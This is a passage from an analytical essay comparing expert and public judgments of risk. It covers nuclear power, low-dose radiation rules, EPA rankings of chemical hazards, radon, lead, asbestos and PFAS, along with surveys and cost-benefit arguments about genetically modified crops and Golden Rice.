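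The engineers seem to have been too optimistic about how often reactors fail, but they did better on the number of deaths. The Reactor Safety Study predicted that the most likely kind of core melt would kill nobody, and researchers have found no clear evidence that Three Mile Island killed anyone. About 30 people died within months of the Chernobyl accident, and nobody at Fukushima died of radiation sickness. Many lay people were much too pessimistic about deaths. In *Rating the Risks*, many respondents expected at least 100,000 in a disastrous year, which is more than even Greenpeace's estimate for Chernobyl over several decades.

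How much the engineers' mistake matters depends on how likely an accident must be for closing reactors to be worth the cost. The German closures removed 12 gigawatts of capacity, or about ten large reactors, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Japan's government estimates that the Fukushima accident cost 21.5 trillion yen, a little under €200 billion. If closing ten reactors eliminates the chance of a €200 billion accident, it is worth the cost only when that chance is above 1.5 percent a year on the lower estimate of the closures' cost (3/200), or 4 percent on the higher one (8/200).

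There have been two accidents on that scale in about 20,000 reactor-years, which gives ten reactors a 0.1 percent chance a year. Even this figure, which is based on the record rather than the engineers' models, is 15 to 40 times too low to justify the closures. At that rate, and using the lower estimate of the closures' cost, an accident would have to do €3 trillion of damage to justify them, about what the German economy produced in a year. A worst case near a large German city might conceivably cost that much, but neither of the two accidents is evidence that a typical one would.

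### Waste, weapons and trust

This arithmetic leaves a lot out, and many opponents of nuclear power would say it misses their main reasons. They also object to nuclear waste, the spread of nuclear weapons and the dishonesty of the people who run reactors. Deschenes accepts that the benefits of closing reactors, such as having less waste to store, are hard to measure.

The United States has about 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel and no permanent place to put it. The federal government had promised to start collecting it in 1998 but never did. The industry says that the fuel is solid, that it would all fit on a football field stacked less than ten yards high, and that its storage in steel and concrete casks has killed no member of the public. Finland has built a deep underground repository, so the obstacle elsewhere is at least partly political. These points address the danger today well, but they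 are less reassuring to someone who doubts that institutions will look after the waste for thousands of years.

Weapons could matter much more than accidents. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Suppose that the world's nuclear power industry raises the yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people by 1 in 100,000. That would add an expected 1,000 deaths a year, or almost 0.4 for each of the roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours that reactors produce, which is more than ten times the rate in the table. Nuclear power would still be safer than gas, but it would not be if the increase were 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows the right figure. The industry answers that international inspectors watch civilian reactors and that most countries with nuclear weapons made the material in military plants. If so, closing reactors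 in Germany, which has no weapons programme, would do almost nothing to prevent a war.

Distrust of operators also has some basis. Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the 2011 accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company, its regulator and the government. People who expected reactors to fail because the operators were careless were in a sense estimating a probability, and they were right about something the engineers' diagrams left out. The industry has responded mainly by having operators inspect each other. American companies set up a body to do this after Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide did the same after Chernobyl. Tokyo Electric belonged to the worldwide group, but its membership didn't prevent the accident.

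Someone who opposes reactors because of waste or weapons still has to accept the deaths from coal or whatever else replaces them, unless the replacement is wind, solar or lower demand. Neidell and colleagues criticize the *precautionary principle*, the view that protection should not wait for proof of harm, for the same reason. They argue that it directs attention to the risk of acting and away from the risk of the alternative.

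### Whether small doses of radiation cause cancer

Experts also disagree about the harm from small doses of radiation. Most regulators use the *linear no-threshold model*, in which the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose and no dose is completely safe. In 2006 the American National Academies estimated that if 100 people each received 10,000 millirems, about one would get cancer from the radiation and about 42 would get it from other causes. If the risk is proportional to the dose, each millirem adds about a one in a million chance of cancer.

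The accident at Three Mile Island exposed about 2 million people to an average of 1 millirem. It caused about two cancers under the linear model, or none under a model with a threshold. No study could show which is right, because around 800,000 of those people would get cancer anyway. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, describes this problem in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) as looking for a very small increase over a very large background.

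The effects of low doses of radiation are hard to detect because a study would need so many people. Suppose researchers compare two groups that are identical except that one has received radiation. By a rough calculation, they need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect of 10,000 millirems. The number grows with the inverse square of the dose, so they need about 4 million in each group at 1,000 millirems and about 400 million at 100 millirems.

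Critics of the linear model rely partly on studies that found no significant harm. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes an Idaho National Laboratory report, whose researchers wrote that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirems when people receive the dose slowly. The Health Physics Society, a professional body, takes a similar view. But small studies would find no significant harm at those doses even if the linear model were right.

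Survivors of the atomic bombs provide better evidence against a straight line. In *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*, Devanney quotes analyses in which their cancer risk curves upwards, so that doubling the dose more than doubles the risk. A small dose would then do less harm than a straight line drawn from large doses suggests. Devanney also argues that cells repair the damage from doses spread over a long time. But a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among those who had received less than 10,000 millirems in total.

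This disagreement affects the cost of nuclear power through a rule called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). Operators must keep doses below fixed limits and reduce them further where reasonable. One way to define "reasonable" is by cost. On the linear model, 1,000 millirems gives someone a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, which is fatal about half the time. If avoiding a death is worth $5 million, as in the Happyville example, preventing that dose is worth $2,500. If there is a threshold and the worker's dose is below it, preventing the dose is worth nothing. The rule sets no such dollar value, and Reason criticizes it for coming to mean "as low as possible".

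In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. The NRC's July 2026 proposal keeps the linear model but drops ALARA. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency decided scientific evidence does not currently support naming a dose below which radiation is safe. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the main dose limits will stay the same and that operators will have to take stricter measures as doses approach those limits. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The public could comment on the NRC's proposal until 31 August, and Texas Public Radio reports that the new rule could take effect early in 2027.

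The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to telling motorists to obey a 55 mph limit and also to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. He says that removing it will help companies design small reactors, and that demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres, makes this urgent. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group. He said that the agency was right to keep the model but that dropping ALARA would expose people to more radiation to save the industry money. He has a point, because if every dose does some harm, as the model assumes, reducing a dose below the limit is worth doing whenever it is cheap enough. Nieh's case rests on the rule's vagueness, which the NRC could have fixed by stating how much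 it is reasonable to spend to avoid a given dose.

The dispute matters little for people who live near a working reactor. Reason puts their extra dose at 0.1 millirem a year, about a twentieth of a chest X-ray, and even on the linear model that is a 1 in 10 million chance of cancer. The dispute matters much more after an accident. Japan told people to leave areas where they might receive 2,000 millirems in a year. On the linear model, each year at that dose would give cancer to about 2 in every 1,000 residents. About 150,000 people left their homes, and the 1,232 deaths attributed to the evacuation come to about 8 per 1,000. Some evacuees would have received far higher doses by staying, and doses fell over time, so these two figures can't show whether the evacuation as a whole was a mistake. But they suggest that moving frail people out of the less contaminated areas was a mistake, even if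 small doses are as harmful as regulators assume.

### What people think of nuclear power now

Americans have become much more supportive of nuclear power. Gallup found that the share in favour rose from 44 percent in 2016 to 61 percent in March 2025, just below the record of 62 percent in 2010. Pew found that 59 percent wanted more nuclear power plants in spring 2025, up from 43 percent in 2020.

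These polls measure support for nuclear power, not how risky people think it is, how much they worry about it or how high a priority they give it. Someone may still think a meltdown is likely but want reactors because electricity is expensive or the climate is warming. So the polls can't show that Americans now agree with the engineers about accidents. They do show that a government that licenses reactors is no longer defying most of the country, though national figures don't measure support among the people who would live next to one.

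German opinion changed as well, but too late to affect the policy. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. A poll that month for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the decision was wrong and 34 percent thought it was right.

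## Chemicals, where the public fears some risks too much and others too little

Pollution is a better test of consistency than nuclear power, because the same experts have judged the public too worried about some pollutants and too calm about others. Most arguments about nuclear power concern a public that feared it too much.

### Waste sites and radon

In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Lee Thomas, asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems. According to EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), they looked at cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and losses such as damage to materials. They judged the risk that remained under existing controls, then compared their results with Roper Organization polls taken between 1984 and 1986. The cancer figures below come from an appendix to their report, EPA's *Unfinished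 Business* (1987).

| Problem | Staff's rank for cancer | Staff's estimate of cancers per year | Public's rank for seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | 1 (tied) | 5,000 to 20,000 | Not listed |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | 1 (tied) | 250, from four substances | 6 |
| Pesticide residues on food | 3 | 6,000 | 7 |
| Other indoor air pollution | 4 (tied) | 3,500 to 6,500 | 10 |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 4 (tied) | 100 to 135, from four substances | 11 |
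| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | 8 | Just over 1,000 | 1 (all chemical waste) |
| Working hazardous waste sites | 13 | Probably under 100 | 1 (all chemical waste) |
| Chemical accidents | 25 | No estimate | 3 |

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from rock and soil. The Roper list omitted radon, but *Comparing perceptions of risk*, a textbook table, includes a March 1990 national poll that covered it. In that poll, 66 percent of Americans called hazardous waste sites a very serious problem and 17 percent said the same of radon, the highest and lowest American figures in the table. Yet the EPA staff estimated that radon caused 5 to 20 times as many cancers as abandoned waste sites, so by their standard the public feared the sites too much and radon too little.

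The polls asked how serious a problem was, so the answers mixed what people believed about a risk with how much it worried them. People's beliefs about their own risk may have been fairly accurate. Of those Roper interviewed, 76 percent put chemical waste among the most serious environmental problems, but only 16 percent thought any of it was close enough to threaten their own health.

Federal spending followed the public's ranking. *Science*'s *Counting on Science at EPA* (1990) reports that in 1987 the EPA spent several billion dollars on cleaning up waste and several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. This spending may still have been justified, because a hazard can be small thanks to the money already spent on it. The EPA report itself made this point, according to *EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (1987) in the activist newsletter Rachel's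 Hazardous Waste News. The report's ranking also leaves out two quantities in the break-even formula, the cost of a precaution and the share of the harm it removes.

The staff's numbers were rough. They estimated the cancers from abandoned waste sites by studying 35 sites and extrapolating to about 25,000. They ranked workers' exposure first because workers may be exposed to more than 20,000 substances, although the staff had cancer estimates for only four. They also ranked problems mainly by the total number of cancers, so a site that was very dangerous to a few neighbours could rank low. In 1990 a panel of 45 outside advisers criticised the methods. The panel agreed that most of the problems near the top belonged there, though its health experts refused to put them in order.

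Other scientists thought that the EPA had exaggerated the danger of radon. The physicist Philip Abelson, in *Radon Today* (1991), predicted that the agency's radon programme would bring great costs, trivial benefits and needless anxiety for millions of people. At the time, most of the evidence came from uranium miners, who had breathed far more radon than most people do at home. But in 2005, two research teams pooled studies of lung cancer patients' homes in Europe and North America, and both found that the risk rose with the amount of radon indoors. The EPA now attributes about 21,000 American lung cancer deaths a year to radon, most of them among smokers.

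Radon is close to a real version of the reversed Happyville, where people trust something dangerous. Suppose a pipe and fan that halve the radon in a house cost $1,500, and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $5 million, as it was in that town. The repair is then worth its cost if the chance of a fatal cancer from the radon is at least 1,500/(0.5 × 5,000,000), or 6 in 10,000. The EPA estimates that someone who has never smoked has about a 7 in 1,000 chance of lung cancer after a lifetime at the radon level where it recommends repairs. Ten years in such a house would bring roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is enough to justify the repair.

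Events in New Jersey came close to an experiment on why people react so differently to the two hazards. An article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation reports that many residents ignored official warnings about natural radon in their basements. But when the state tried to use a quarry near the town of Vernon to dispose of soil from an old luminous paint factory, residents threatened civil disobedience and stopped it. That soil also gave off radon, though state experts thought the danger insignificant.

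Some of this difference is reasonable. People may object to a small risk that someone else imposes on them while accepting a larger natural one, and the EPA staff deliberately left such considerations out of their ranking. But resentment of the state's plan for the quarry can't explain why someone would leave a larger risk in their own basement. A resident who worried that radon in the soil might cause cancer had an even stronger reason to test the house.

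### Moving money to larger risks

Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, based a programme of reform on gaps like this. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) he argued that public alarm leads Congress to pass rigid laws, that regulators make cautious assumptions when the science is uncertain, and that the resulting rules and warnings alarm the public again. His best-known example is a waste site in New Hampshire where a company fought a court case over the last $9.3 million of a clean-up. The site was a swamp, so no children were eating soil there. Even without the extra spending, children could have eaten small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The spending would have raised this to 245 days.

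Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants with experience in several agencies and in Congress. The group would have authority across agencies and some protection from politics, and it would compare programmes and shift resources towards the ones that saved more lives. The design doesn't favour relaxing rules over tightening them, since the same group could stop the digging in the swamp and spend more on radon or vaccines.

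Sunstein calls this the technocratic view. At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joe Biden called such thinking "incredibly presumptuous and elitist". Biden accepted that coal dust kills more people than nuclear power, but he argued that Americans' priorities came from their culture and that it was wrong to assume the figures would change their minds. This is a good reply when people know the facts and still care more about one kind of death than another. It is much weaker for radon, because *EPA Journal* gives lack of information as the most obvious reason why the public and the staff disagreed.

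Hamilton and Viscusi quantified Breyer's complaint in *How Costly Is "Clean"?* (1999), a study of 150 sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. At most of the sites, they expected the clean-up to prevent less than a tenth of one cancer, at a cost of more than $100 million for each cancer prevented. The radon repair above costs about $3 million for each cancer prevented, even for a single resident who has never smoked and stays for ten years. But they found that a few sites posed nearly all of the danger, and that the most effective 5 percent of the spending removed over 99 percent of the cancer risk. They therefore advised cleaning up the worst sites and doing much less at the rest.

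Those figures count only cancer. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) compared babies born near waste sites before and after clean-ups and found that the clean-ups reduced birth defects by roughly 20 to 25 percent. So the public may have been less wrong about waste sites than the cancer estimates suggest. A method can apply the same standard to fear and complacency and still favour one side if it counts only the harms that are easy to measure.

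*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates of what different measures cost for each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Tammy Tengs and John Graham, at Harvard, then calculated what would happen if the money spent on 185 measures with national data went to the cheapest ways of saving life instead.

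According to Tengs's summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective ones would have saved 1,230,000 years of life, and the difference is equivalent to about 60,000 lives a year. At the time, hospitals screened only 80 percent of black newborns for sickle cell anaemia, though screening cost $236 per year of life saved. Radiation controls at phosphorus plants were fully in force, at $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 from these controls to screening would have added 192 years to children's lives.

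This rule is also direction-neutral, because neglect violates it as much as excess does. Even for a single substance, some regulations can pass and others fail. Banning asbestos cost about $29,000 per year of life saved in brake blocks and more than $66 million in automatic transmissions.

The figure of 60,000 lives is much less secure. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that the EPA had never put 79 of them into effect. For instance, a court had overturned its asbestos bans in 1991. Yet Tengs said that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. If so, the study counted spending on at least 59 environmental rules that never took effect, and reallocated money that no one was spending. Tengs answered that experts had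 reported some voluntary compliance. Heinzerling thought it implausible that companies would choose to bear such large costs, and she seems right.

Heinzerling also found that more than half of the potential gain was in medicine and less than 2 percent would come from moving money within the EPA. Much of what the study found was a failure to provide cheap medical care, so it is poor evidence that fear of chemicals kills 60,000 people a year, although Graham described the deaths as "statistical murder" and people often used the figure to argue against regulation.

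A neutral programme can also become one-sided when politicians apply only half of it. Jonathan Lash, an environmental official in Vermont who helped lead the 1990 panel, told *Science* that under President Reagan "setting priorities was a euphemism for cutting". Money saved on one hazard doesn't automatically go to another. At many waste sites the polluter pays for the clean-up, so a weaker rule saves the company money but doesn't fund any work on radon. The EPA couldn't easily move its own money either. Officials estimated that, because of laws and fixed costs, it could reallocate only about 5 percent of its budget.

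Graham was later able to apply the programme himself as head of the White House office that reviews regulations. He writes in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008) that cost-benefit analysis also helped him protect and advance life-saving rules in an administration friendly to business. He is hardly a neutral judge of his own record, but the case of leaded petrol gives his claim some independent support. In 1985, under Reagan, EPA economists calculated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead were several times the costs, and the agency cut the permitted amount by about 90 percent.

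### What toxicologists and the public think about dose

The EPA staff's ranking shows how the public and experts disagreed about whole problems. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements in *Intuitive Toxicology*. They asked 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, the same questions, then put some of those questions to larger groups, including more than 3,000 people nationwide.

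Toxicologists and lay people differed most about dose. Toxicologists assume that any substance is harmful in a large enough dose and that most poisons do little in a small enough one. Lay people understood this about prescription drugs, but tended to regard other chemicals as either safe or dangerous regardless of dose. Fewer than a quarter of the national sample recognised that exposure to a carcinogen doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. In Portland, 40 percent said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals in daily life. People may not adjust their response to the size of a risk even when they have the numbers, as *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) found with arsenic in water.

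About 30 percent of the public did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about. If everyone in the United States at that time had faced this risk, it would have caused about 25 cancers over their lifetimes, or one every three years. Under the linear no-threshold model, too, no dose is completely safe, but many people mistakenly believed that a tiny dose brought a large risk.

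This belief can produce both errors. People fear a trace of pesticide too much because it seems as bad as a large dose, while they consider a familiar gas in the basement safe no matter how much of it there is. This explanation goes beyond what the survey tested, but it would fit the reversal between waste sites and radon.

The toxicologists disagreed with each other too. Many doubted that animal tests, on which most chemical regulation depends, could predict harm to people. Lay people were just as divided, but their trust in the tests rose sharply when they heard that one had found evidence of cancer. Toxicologists employed by industry considered chemicals more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. They also had somewhat more confidence in animal tests generally, but when a test found cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied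 to humans.

*Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995), a Canadian survey, also found that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their employer, gender and worldview. Employers may attract scientists who already agree with them, so this doesn't prove that working for an employer changes a scientist's judgment. Either way, whether experts say a chemical is safe could vary with who employs them.

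### Lead, asbestos and PFAS

Industry's experts had great influence over leaded petrol. In 1924 five workers died after making the additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Newspapers reported the deaths with alarm, and New York City and several other places banned the petrol. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might create different conditions and asked for further public research.

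Companies that profited from the additive paid for most of the research that followed. For decades the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He held that lead was naturally present in the body and harmless below a threshold. American regulators began to remove lead from petrol only in the 1970s. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. Judged by the official experts' view in 1926, the newspapers and the cities feared leaded petrol too much, but they were closer to the truth than the experts were.

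The authorities recognised that asbestos was hazardous but badly underestimated the risk. In 1968 a committee of the British Occupational Hygiene Society proposed a limit of 2 fibres per millilitre of air. It expected fewer than 1 in 100 workers to develop even early signs of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, over a working life at that level. The committee relied on records from a single asbestos company's factory and did not base the limit on cancer. Ten years later the epidemiologist Julian Peto estimated that about 1 in 10 men who worked at the limit for 50 years might die of diseases caused by asbestos. Britain finished banning asbestos in 1999, but about 5,000 people a year still die there from past exposure.

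A factory worker in 1960 could have badly underestimated the danger of asbestos, but fear of it has also gone too far. In the 1980s American schools spent heavily on removing it from their buildings. In 1990 the EPA advised that undamaged asbestos was usually best left in place, because careless removal could put more fibres into the air.

PFAS are thousands of synthetic chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, and many of them hardly break down in nature. A DuPont plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, leaked one of them, PFOA, into drinking water for decades. In 1991 DuPont set an internal guideline of 1 part per billion for PFOA in drinking water. In 2002 a state team announced a safe level of 150 parts per billion. The state had set up the team under an agreement with DuPont, and its members included company scientists. In 2012 a panel of epidemiologists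 who had studied about 69,000 local people reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2024 the EPA adopted a legal limit of 4 parts per trillion, which is 37,500 times lower than the level the state's team had called safe.

The EPA estimated that its 2024 limits on six PFAS would cost about $1.5 billion a year and bring quantified benefits of about the same amount, so the case for the rule depends on harms that the agency could not put into dollars. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep the limits for PFOA and a similar chemical, PFOS, but planned to give water suppliers until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them. It also planned to withdraw the limits for the other four.

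The United States therefore began 2026 planning to loosen its rules, while European rules became stricter. Since 12 January 2026, European Union countries have had to meet PFAS limits for drinking water, generally 100 parts per trillion for the sum of 20 of the chemicals. This is still far looser than the American limit for PFOA. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from the start of the year. European regulators have been considering a 2023 proposal to restrict nearly the whole family, with exceptions for some uses.

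### Counting false alarms

A few disasters can't show how often reassurance fails, since people remember the failures. The European Environment Agency tried to examine the opposite mistake in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). In one chapter, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They concluded that a government had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist in only four of them: the swine flu American officials expected in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease. In most of the others, the hazard was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or no government had regulated the suspected hazard.

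This is a useful check on lists of supposed scares, but 4 in 88 is not the rate at which regulators raise false alarms, because the 88 were cases somebody had complained about and nobody knows how many alarms there were in total. The figure also depends on which cases the researchers treated as unsettled.

False alarms are also harder to discover than false reassurances. If regulators wrongly permit a chemical, people keep using it, and researchers can eventually count those who become ill. If regulators wrongly ban one, exposure stops and so does most of the research, so the ban may never be proved unnecessary. The definition of a false alarm also leaves out spending too much on small but real risks. Breyer's swamp would not count, because the waste was real, even if removing the last of it was worth almost nothing. Much of the technocrats' complaint is about this kind of spending, so the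 count does little to answer it.

### Whether to trust a warning more than a reassurance

Believing experts when they warn and doubting them when they reassure would have worked for lead, asbestos, PFAS and radon, but not for undamaged asbestos in schools or, on the cancer estimates at least, for most waste sites.

Asking what the experts had to gain works better. The EPA staff who ranked waste sites low were playing down a problem that brought their agency billions of dollars, so their reassurance was more credible than Kehoe's. Warnings can be doubted on the same grounds. Firms that remove asbestos or install radon fans profit from alarm, so a householder should want a second opinion before paying them.

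It also matters whether the research could have found the opposite result. The committee on leaded petrol had only a few months to examine 252 men, so it had little chance of detecting slow damage and none of detecting damage to children. Its failure to find harm was weak evidence of safety, just as small studies are weak evidence that low doses of radiation are harmless. Warnings can also be poorly supported. EPA staff estimated that pesticides on food caused 6,000 cancers a year by extrapolating from seven chemicals to about 200.

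Both questions apply equally to warnings and reassurances. In practice, someone who asks them will probably doubt reassurances about chemicals more often than warnings, because manufacturers pay for much of the research and a short study can easily miss a slow poison. That justifies more suspicion of some reassurances, but not a general policy of siding with whichever expert is more worried.

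## Genetically modified crops and objections that are not about probability

Disputes about reactors and chemicals are mostly about how harmful they are. People who object to genetically modified (GM) crops often have other reasons too. Some think that scientists shouldn't interfere with nature, and others don't want a few companies to own the world's seeds. The break-even formula leaves these reasons out. So anyone who wants to override the public on GM crops has to ask whether the government would be correcting a mistake or overruling people's values.

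### What scientists and the public believe

Pew Research Center (2015) reported that 88 percent of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. This was the widest gap on any issue in the surveys, including evolution and climate change. According to Agri-Pulse (2015), 57 percent of the public called GM food unsafe, and Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

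The result depends on the question. In 2016 Pew asked whether GM food was better or worse for people's health than other food, and Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016) reports that 39 percent said worse. By 2018 that share was 49 percent. A Pew survey published in 2020 again asked about safety, but let people answer that they didn't know enough to say. About a third of Americans chose that answer, 38 percent called GM food unsafe and 27 percent called it safe, so many of the 57 percent in the earlier safety poll may have been guessing. These figures measure what people believe about GM food, not how much they worry about it or how high a priority they consider it.

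The scientists in Pew's survey worked in many fields, so their opinions are weaker evidence than a review of the research. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review of about 900 studies and other publications. The committee examined the chemical make-up of GM crops and experiments that fed them to animals. It also compared disease records from North America, where people had eaten GM food for about 20 years, with those from western Europe, where people had eaten very little. It found no differences in the patterns of cancer, obesity, kidney disease or allergies that GM food could explain, and no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier than conventional ones.

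That is a much better test than the 1926 committee on leaded petrol could make in a few months, but the National Academies acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect and that many of the animal experiments were small. Most of the crops had been modified only to survive weedkiller or resist insects, so the result can't show that every future GM crop will be safe. The Academies' committee recommended testing new crops based on their traits, regardless of how they were produced.

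### Opponents who say that no benefit could justify it

In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) examined whether opponents were weighing risks at all. In 2013 they recruited 1,022 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Participants said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". After the researchers excluded 56 people who gave contradictory answers, 64 percent of the rest were opposed, and 71 percent of those opponents wanted a ban whatever the risks and benefits. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin later found that most opponents in the United States took this absolute position, as did 87 percent of opponents in Germany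 and 93 percent in France.

Absolute opponents also felt more disgust when they imagined someone eating GM food, averaging 5.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. In three of the four stories they read, participants were more disgusted when the person eating the food didn't know it was modified. Scott and her co-authors suspect that participants were reacting to deception by the seller. If so, a label would meet part of the objection without a ban.

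It is doubtful that so many people really hold an absolute view. In the same survey, 72 percent of participants whose answers were consistent also wanted to ban fishing that kills dolphins, whatever the benefits. Few of them would probably insist on that ban if a coastal town were starving. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argued that absolute opponents were still responding to harm. In their reanalysis, perceived risk explained 30 times as much of the variation in these opponents' moral judgments as disgust did. Scott and her co-authors rejected that claim, but in their own analysis perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions much more strongly than disgust did (0.55 against 0.12 on a common scale). Other psychologists questioned their measure of disgust and thought people found GM food creepy because they sensed an uncertain threat.

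In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues also tested whether arguments could change people's minds. Some of the 355 online participants rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness among the poor, before giving their own views. Of these, 29 percent were absolutely opposed, compared with 35 percent of those who answered before seeing the arguments. The researchers concluded that the arguments made no reliable difference, but with so few participants, the results are compatible with a true fall of up to about 16 percentage points.

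If the absolute opponents mean what they say, evidence about safety is irrelevant to them. A government that allowed GM food would then be overruling a moral view, and it couldn't justify that with the toxicologists' estimate of the risk. But a moral view doesn't automatically entitle its holders to a ban. Some people object absolutely to pork or blood transfusions, and governments usually protect their right to refuse these without banning them for everyone else. If Gray and Schein are right, many of these opponents object because they think GM food is dangerous, so the experts' estimate is relevant.

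### What the strongest opponents know

Fernbach and colleagues (2019), who included all three researchers from the absolutism study, asked 501 Americans to rate their opposition to GM food and their own understanding of it, each from 1 to 7. The participants then judged 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and received a score between −45 and 45. According to the fitted trends, the strongest opponents scored about 8 points lower than people with no opposition but rated their own understanding about 1.6 points higher.

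This result was weaker in France and Germany, in samples of about 500 people each. Stronger opponents again claimed to know more, but their test scores were not lower by a statistically significant amount. The researchers found no significant pattern of this kind for climate change. In a separate survey of 537 Americans, 73 percent gave food safety or health as the main reason for their concern, and extreme opponents were more likely than moderate ones to do so. This is evidence against the idea that most opponents don't care about risk, though people may cite safety because it sounds more respectable than disgust.

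If people oppose GM food because of mistakes they are confident about, their confidence is no evidence of danger, and a government has a better case for using the experts' estimate. It also has a reason to try education first, although overconfident people may be hard to teach. But someone who is wrong about electrons can still know exactly how much a seed contract costs a small farm. The test measured knowledge relevant to whether GM food is poisonous, so its results are of little use in judging objections to patents or pesticides.

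Some people who did not fear GM food were overconfident too. Those with almost no opposition to it rated their understanding somewhat higher than mild opponents did. Anyone who discounts the opinions of confident opponents because they fail a science test should also discount those of confident supporters who fail it.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the best-known case in which opposition to a GM crop may have led to deaths. White rice contains no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. To help children in families that eat little besides rice, scientists added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which turns it yellow. The World Health Organization has estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year because they lack vitamin A, and that half of them die within a year.

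Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) reports an estimate by the researcher Abi Olvera that delaying the rice had killed about 106,000 children in 11 countries where rice is a large part of the diet, and had left another 210,000 to 425,000 blind. Over 20 years, that would be about 5,300 deaths a year, a small fraction of the 125,000 to 250,000 that the World Health Organization's figures imply. In 2014 the economists Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that a decade's delay in India alone had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life.

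Estimates like these depend on when the rice could have reached people and how many would have eaten it. The first version, in 2000, contained little beta-carotene. A much richer one followed in 2005, but in 2014 its developers reported that their leading variety yielded less than ordinary rice, and they later switched to another. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these problems, more than activists, had kept the rice from farmers. But strict rules that campaigners had helped bring about slowed the research, and protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013. Other measures also reduced the number of children the rice could have saved. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40 percent to 15 percent between 2003 and 2008 without the rice.

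It is therefore unfair to blame Greenpeace for every death in Olvera's estimate, but the case for the rice holds even if the true number is much lower. Suppose the rice would save only a tenth as many children, or 530 a year, and its opponents fear a hidden danger that would kill 10,000. A ban that removed this danger would save more lives than the rice only if the annual chance of the disaster was above 5.3 percent (530/10,000). Nobody had eaten Golden Rice on a large scale, but the record of other GM foods gives no reason to expect a risk anywhere near that size.

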